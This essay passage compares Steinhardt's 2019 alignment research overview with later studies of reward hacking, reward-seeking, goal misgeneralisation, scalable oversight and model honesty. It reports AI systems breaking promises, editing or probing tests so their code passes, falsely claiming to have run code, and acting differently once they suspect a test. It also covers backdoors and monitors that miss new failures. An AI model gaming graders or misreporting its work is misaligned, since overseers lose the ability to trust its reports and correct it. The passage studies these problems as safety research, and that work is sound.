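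Paul Christiano, another co-author of the 2016 paper, questioned the first reason in the comments. Suppose a company scores a product's reliability and speed, and launches it once the scores total 12. If reliability is stuck at 5, the company waits until speed reaches 7. If research raises reliability to 7, the company can launch when speed is only 5, so the product launches earlier but is also more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he would treat it as roughly the only factor. If the company launches whenever reliability reaches 7, better research brings the launch forward without making the product more reliable at launch.

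Critch's model is plausible for faults a company can see before launch, such as a speech recogniser that fails in noisy rooms. It is less plausible for rare failures, because neither the company nor its customers can tell beforehand whether the product has reached the required level.

Critch illustrated how demanding that level could be by imagining society performing a risky operation a million times, such as handing a task to an AI system. To be even 55% sure that none of the million ends in catastrophe, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. A thousand safe trials would not establish this, because even if conditions never changed, they would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which is some 5,000 times too high. Conditions would also change, so Critch recognised that whether the operation would stay safe was a question of out-of-distribution robustness.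 For this reason he gave the field 4/10 for educational value. Christiano replied that answering such questions was basically the goal of the research, and that Critch had said little about why it would not succeed.

Steinhardt had emphasised robustness because powerful AI would itself change the world, perhaps quickly. Critch did not dispute this, and wrote that society creates many of the changes it must then adapt to, and that AI systems' inputs will change as society does. But he complained that most robustness researchers did not think about their subject in this way. Experiments of the time, such as Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted images, give his complaint some support.

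Critch's objection is therefore stronger against robustness research as people practised it in 2020 than against Steinhardt's reason for wanting it. Commercial pressure should lead companies to fix failures that customers notice and complain about. It offers less protection in the case Steinhardt had in mind, where AI changes conditions faster than companies can learn from their mistakes.

The objection also applies to alignment more broadly. Critch said that about half his motivation for writing was that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, which he thought inadequate for a world with many of both. Even if every system served its own user faithfully, competition between them could destabilize society. Steinhardt had explicitly set aside conflicts between people, so the overview does not address this problem. Christiano thought that markets, governments and other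 existing institutions could handle much of it once individual systems were aligned, and asked what technical research would add. Critch answered that systems would have to be built from the start to be transparent and visibly fair to everyone else, and that making them more faithful to their users would not achieve this.

### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Two years after the overview, Steinhardt co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three others (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper divided safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events. Monitoring covers spotting misuse, judging when to trust a model's answers and finding out what a model can do. Alignment means giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those safely. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such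 as cyberattacks and poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

Steinhardt had placed robustness within technical alignment. In the 2021 paper the two are separate, and alignment covers only objectives. Most of the overview's problems still have a recognisable counterpart:

| Overview (2019) | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Robustness to rare events and attacks; anomaly detection and calibration, under monitoring |
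| Reward learning | Value learning and the gaming of proxies, under alignment |
| Scalable reward generation | No heading of its own |
| Acting conservatively | Cautious and reversible action, under alignment |
| Counterfactual reasoning | No heading of its own |
| Detecting failures in advance | Hidden functions and capabilities, under monitoring |
| Methodological understanding and system-building | No headings of their own |

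Scalable reward generation, or the supply of good training signals, is the most important problem in the overview that Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as a problem in its own right. They discuss systems that learn to deceive the people whose approval they are trained to win, and they suggest building tools to verify statements that people can't check in a reasonable time, perhaps by having AI systems argue against each other. But they present these tools as remedies for gaming a proxy.

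Many of the additions came from recent progress in large models. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had set out to teach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted large research groups to scan new models for dangerous abilities, and to test their detection methods by planting hidden functions in models. They also covered backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves on a chosen signal. For example, a face-recognition system might open a door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The 2021 agenda also includes detecting deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had left out of the 2016 paper.

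In the section on robustness, which is relevant to Critch's argument about incentives, Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that developers have reasons to make systems partly robust, but argued that these incentives tend not to extend to rare, unprecedented events. They pointed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and to each other, and erased a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The programs had helped to create the unfamiliar conditions in which they failed. In a later co-written post, Hendrycks added that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data and still not solved the problem. Tesla also had a strong commercial incentive to solve it, so its lack of success by then counts against leaving robustness entirely to industry.

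However, the authors rated some problems as more important than robustness. They gave anomaly detection, learning human values and preventing proxy gaming three points out of three for importance, and gave both of their robustness problems two. They also gave robustness against attacks the lowest score for neglect, as it was already one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, a view close to Critch's. They gave unintended consequences, the heading that includes cautious action, the lowest score for tractability, meaning they did not expect even a large research effort to achieve much yet.

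Hendrycks later explained that he and his coauthors wrote the 2021 paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In presentation, the paper is closer to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" than to the overview, which Shah had praised for making the connection to alignment clear.

### How much influence can be shown

None of the 210 references in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is to Steinhardt's overview, and the paper's survey of earlier agendas goes from Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper to Critch and Krueger's 2020 report. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their work as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list, written with five years of hindsight. They must have known about the overview, since Steinhardt was one of them and another had summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter. They may have preferred not to cite an unpublished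 Google Doc, but they cited a video of a Tesla presentation and a company blog post, so its informality alone doesn't fully explain the omission.

In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, Steinhardt lists the three documents together as position papers on research agendas for AI safety. This confirms that he regarded the overview as a serious statement of priorities, but not that the 2021 agenda grew out of it. The profile also lists current work on unintended consequences where many people and many systems interact, a subject much closer to Critch's concerns than anything in the overview's definition of alignment.

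Shared authorship and a common source, the 2016 paper that Steinhardt and John Schulman both worked on, could explain most of the similarity between the 2019 and 2021 documents. Hendrycks had been publishing on detecting unfamiliar inputs since 2017. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of research groups, lists distribution shift as the problem Steinhardt's lab works on. People with these interests would probably have included robustness and proxy rewards in their 2021 list even without the overview.

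The recommendations are better evidence of influence, because Larks and the people who compiled the reading lists chose to send readers to this particular document. They show that the overview served as an introduction to the field for at least three years, but not how many people read it or whether anyone chose a research project because of it. Any effect on the research agendas that followed is therefore a plausible guess.

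## How the overview's claims compare with later evidence

### Reward hacking

Steinhardt thought that reward hacking was growing in deployed systems, and that optimising a proxy hard enough would eventually do harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the claim about proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a true reward that was not used in training. The largest neural networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment.

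For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward was for short commutes and the proxy was for high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, but networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute. Pan and colleagues called these sudden changes phase transitions and warned that extrapolating from smaller agents would not catch them all.

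They also checked whether this happened only with proxies that were bad from the start. For most of the proxies, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across 30 runs of the same trained agent, even when a more capable agent did worse on the true reward. As in the bleach example, the correlation would have given a designer little warning.

Two of the five failures are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost points because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more but used more insulin, which counted as a failure for a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. Many people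 would prefer the larger network's choice in both cases, so the disagreement is about what the true reward should be.

The three traffic failures are much clearer. But four proxies caused no such damage at the sizes tested, and in Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving while rarely shooting also tended to score more points as they grew. The overview's claim accurately describes a common danger, but it doesn't hold in every case.

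### From exploiting a score to seeking it

Unlike the agents in these simulations, a language model may have a concept of a reward function, since its training data includes a great deal about how people train and test AI. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's coding, an automated grader usually scores its answers, for example by running tests on the code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model to try to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its users or developers want, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

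To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If $R_1$ is the share of answers using comprehensions from the first copy and $R_2$ the share from the second, then

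$$\text{gap} = R_1 - R_2$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The conflict between grader and users is essential. In early trials with documents about only one party, models concluded that the others probably wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was pronounced on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

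In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
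|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not show that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the model could keep its promises, and mostly did when it believed the grader would reward that.

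Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave a similar result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that passed tests by editing the test files. On simple Python tasks, this version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap from 2 points to 15.

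The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the method assumes that the invented documents changed only the intended beliefs. The evidence also concerns unreleased versions of o3. For a released model, Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Some of the model's submissions included code designed to reveal hidden tests. METR's finding supports Steinhardt's impression that the problem was growing, although it measures behaviour in tests and not how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

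Language models have also changed the problem. The cleaning robot that pours away bleach follows a bad formula without knowing who wrote it. A reward-seeking language model can infer what its grader rewards, and can switch to a new target when its beliefs about the grader change. Correcting the formula therefore only partly solves the problem, because the model may learn what the corrected grader checks without adopting the purpose of those checks.

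### Why training spreads such traits

Part of the answer may be that a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at a task and sounds boastful in 20. Fifteen of the boastful attempts are correct, as are 40 of the other 80. Training gives each correct attempt three times the weight of a wrong one. The boastful attempts therefore have 50 of the 210 units of total weight, so their share rises from 20% to about 24%, even though tone did not affect the grading.

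Biologists describe the same process in evolution with the Price equation. If $z$ measures the trait and $w$ is the weight an attempt receives, a simple form of the equation gives the change in the trait's average as

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$, the covariance, measures how strongly the trait and the weight go together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation with an artificial trait that went along with good answers but did not appear in the reward function. The equation tracked the trait's spread very well over repeated rounds of training. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread at all, however well it would have gone with reward.

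Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, whereas a habit suited to one kind gets no reward on the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

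The overview treats robustness and reward learning as separate problems, but if the prediction is right, the varied training that Amodei and colleagues had suggested for robustness could also make a model more inclined to seek reward.

### Noticing the unfamiliar and asking for help

The overview's second claim is that a system should notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and act cautiously. In a well-known failure of this kind, which Højmark and colleagues also mention, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way.

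Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such unintended goals on a larger scale. They trained agents in more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 environments outside their training. They started from the premise that nobody had a principled way to use an agent's training history to predict what it would do in a new environment. This is less optimistic than Hendrycks's view in 2019 that robustness mostly needed time and effort.

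Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at CHAI, has built a research agenda around generalisation and caution. In one of its theoretical projects, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) considered an agent that makes a long series of decisions, some of which could be disastrous and irreversible. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only occasionally. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the agent's aim is to maximise the product

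$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

An agent's chance of getting through a task safely is the product of its chances at each step, so it can be much lower than their average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of getting through them all safely.

Most learning methods that come with mathematical guarantees rely on trying everything and recovering from mistakes, which is impossible when some mistakes can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent in this setting must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that the agent can ask less and less often, while its performance approaches the mentor's, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.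 This is a precise version of Steinhardt's idea that a system could start with incomplete instructions and clarify them as needed. The result requires a mentor who knows the safe action and an agent that can tell which situations are similar.

The second condition was a problem in an experiment with the coin game. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues let an agent hand control to a more reliable one when it seemed uncertain. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask for help only after it had already made a mistake. The researchers found signs that the agent did not represent the coin internally at all, because running right had always worked. Moving the coin therefore changed nothing relevant to the agent, though a human would see it as a drastic change.

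Language models give more usable signals of when they are wrong, at least on simple questions. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities the models assigned to their answers were badly calibrated. But models that did well on the questions tended to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. A developer could therefore set a cut-off below which the model declines to answer, even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

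The work on reward-seeking suggests a harder case. For a reward-seeking model, the most important change in its surroundings may be whether anyone is grading it. Such a model could detect that change and respond by becoming less careful. The overview was right that a system needs to respond sensibly once it detects a change, but detection helps only if the system has a reason to be cautious. It is still an open question whether developers can reliably produce such caution in capable agents.

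### Judging work that people can't check

Steinhardt's third claim, that people would struggle to judge what powerful systems do, is now a working assumption at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan that Shah, Irpan and colleagues there published in 2025, covers very capable AI, including systems whose work human experts could no longer easily assess.

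The plan's main answer is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. The aim is for people to judge an output as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it. In debate, for example, one copy of a model defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a person judges between them. If a program contains a subtle security hole, one of the debaters, rather than the judge, has to find it and explain it clearly enough for the judge to understand. Language models make this far more practical than it was for most game-playing agents, because they can put their objections into words.

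Shah and colleagues supplement oversight with a second line of defence, which consists of monitoring the model and restricting what it can access. These measures are meant to limit the harm if oversight fails during training and the model ends up with bad aims. Like the overview, their plan allows for the training signal being wrong.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how well layered oversight would work. They had stronger and weaker language models compete in games that represented different kinds of supervision. One game was a debate in front of a judge. In another, one model hid a security flaw in code and a second model tried to find it. From the results, they estimated how each side's chances of winning changed with its general ability. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger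 one, which then supervised an even stronger one.

They measured ability with Elo ratings and looked at a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to score about ten points out of eleven at that gap. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time in the hidden-flaw game, and the rates fell further for stronger systems. Leike and colleagues had wondered in 2018 whether errors would grow as one AI helped to evaluate the next, and in these calculations the extra layers did not keep those errors under control.

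The percentages depend on the chosen games and on curves fitted to them, so they aren't forecasts for any real system. But they make Steinhardt's worry more specific by showing that the difficulty of oversight varied greatly with the task. Oversight worked much better in debate than in the search for a hidden flaw, so a developer might need different methods for checking a model's arguments and its code. Reward-seeking adds to the problem because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that aims at the judgement of a flawed grader will pursue work that looks correct over work that is correct.

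### Testing and argument

Steinhardt wanted researchers to look for failures by experiment as well as by reasoning, and he has since made this a large part of his own work. His organisation, Transluce, builds tools for examining AI systems. Its report *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes how human testers and automated investigator agents questioned o3. The model often claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken. In one case it said it had run code on a laptop, which it could not do, and it invented further details when challenged. OpenAI's other reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models did.

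It is hard to imagine a thought experiment that would have predicted a model falsely claiming to have run code on a laptop, as Transluce found. An argument might well have predicted the general tendency of models to misreport how they reached their answers, since training that rewards correct final answers does little to encourage honest descriptions of the process. Transluce used AI agents to search many more conversations than its staff could have held. This is red-teaming as the overview described it, but on a scale that was impractical in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI described turning failures it had observed into evaluations. These resemble the overview's checklists of known failure modes, with the advantage that developers can rerun them on every new model.

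Steinhardt linked the failures of present systems to those of future ones in a 2023 talk, but the link has limits. Pan and colleagues had tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On one traffic problem, their best detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector they listed scored below 60% on at least one problem. A detector that worked well on familiar failures could therefore be nearly useless on new ones.

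Language models may recognise that they are being tested, a difficulty that did not arise with image classifiers. When Højmark and colleagues told models in the prompt what users and graders wanted, some reasoned that they were being tested and chose the users' preference because they expected that to score well. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast between the two preferences as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. Taken at face value, these answers would have looked like evidence of good intentions. The researchers used invented documents largely to avoid this problem, but they were unsure whether the method would keep working on models that could notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

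Problems like these led Apollo Research, whose staff led that study, to change its priorities. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations are now its second priority because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It puts more effort into studying how trends such as longer training tasks shape a model's behaviour. This brings back some abstract reasoning, which researchers can now check against measurements. They had argued for years that reinforcement learning would favour models that track their grader, and the o3 experiments provided measurements to check that argument against. The work on how traits spread aims to predict future measurements before anyone trains the model.
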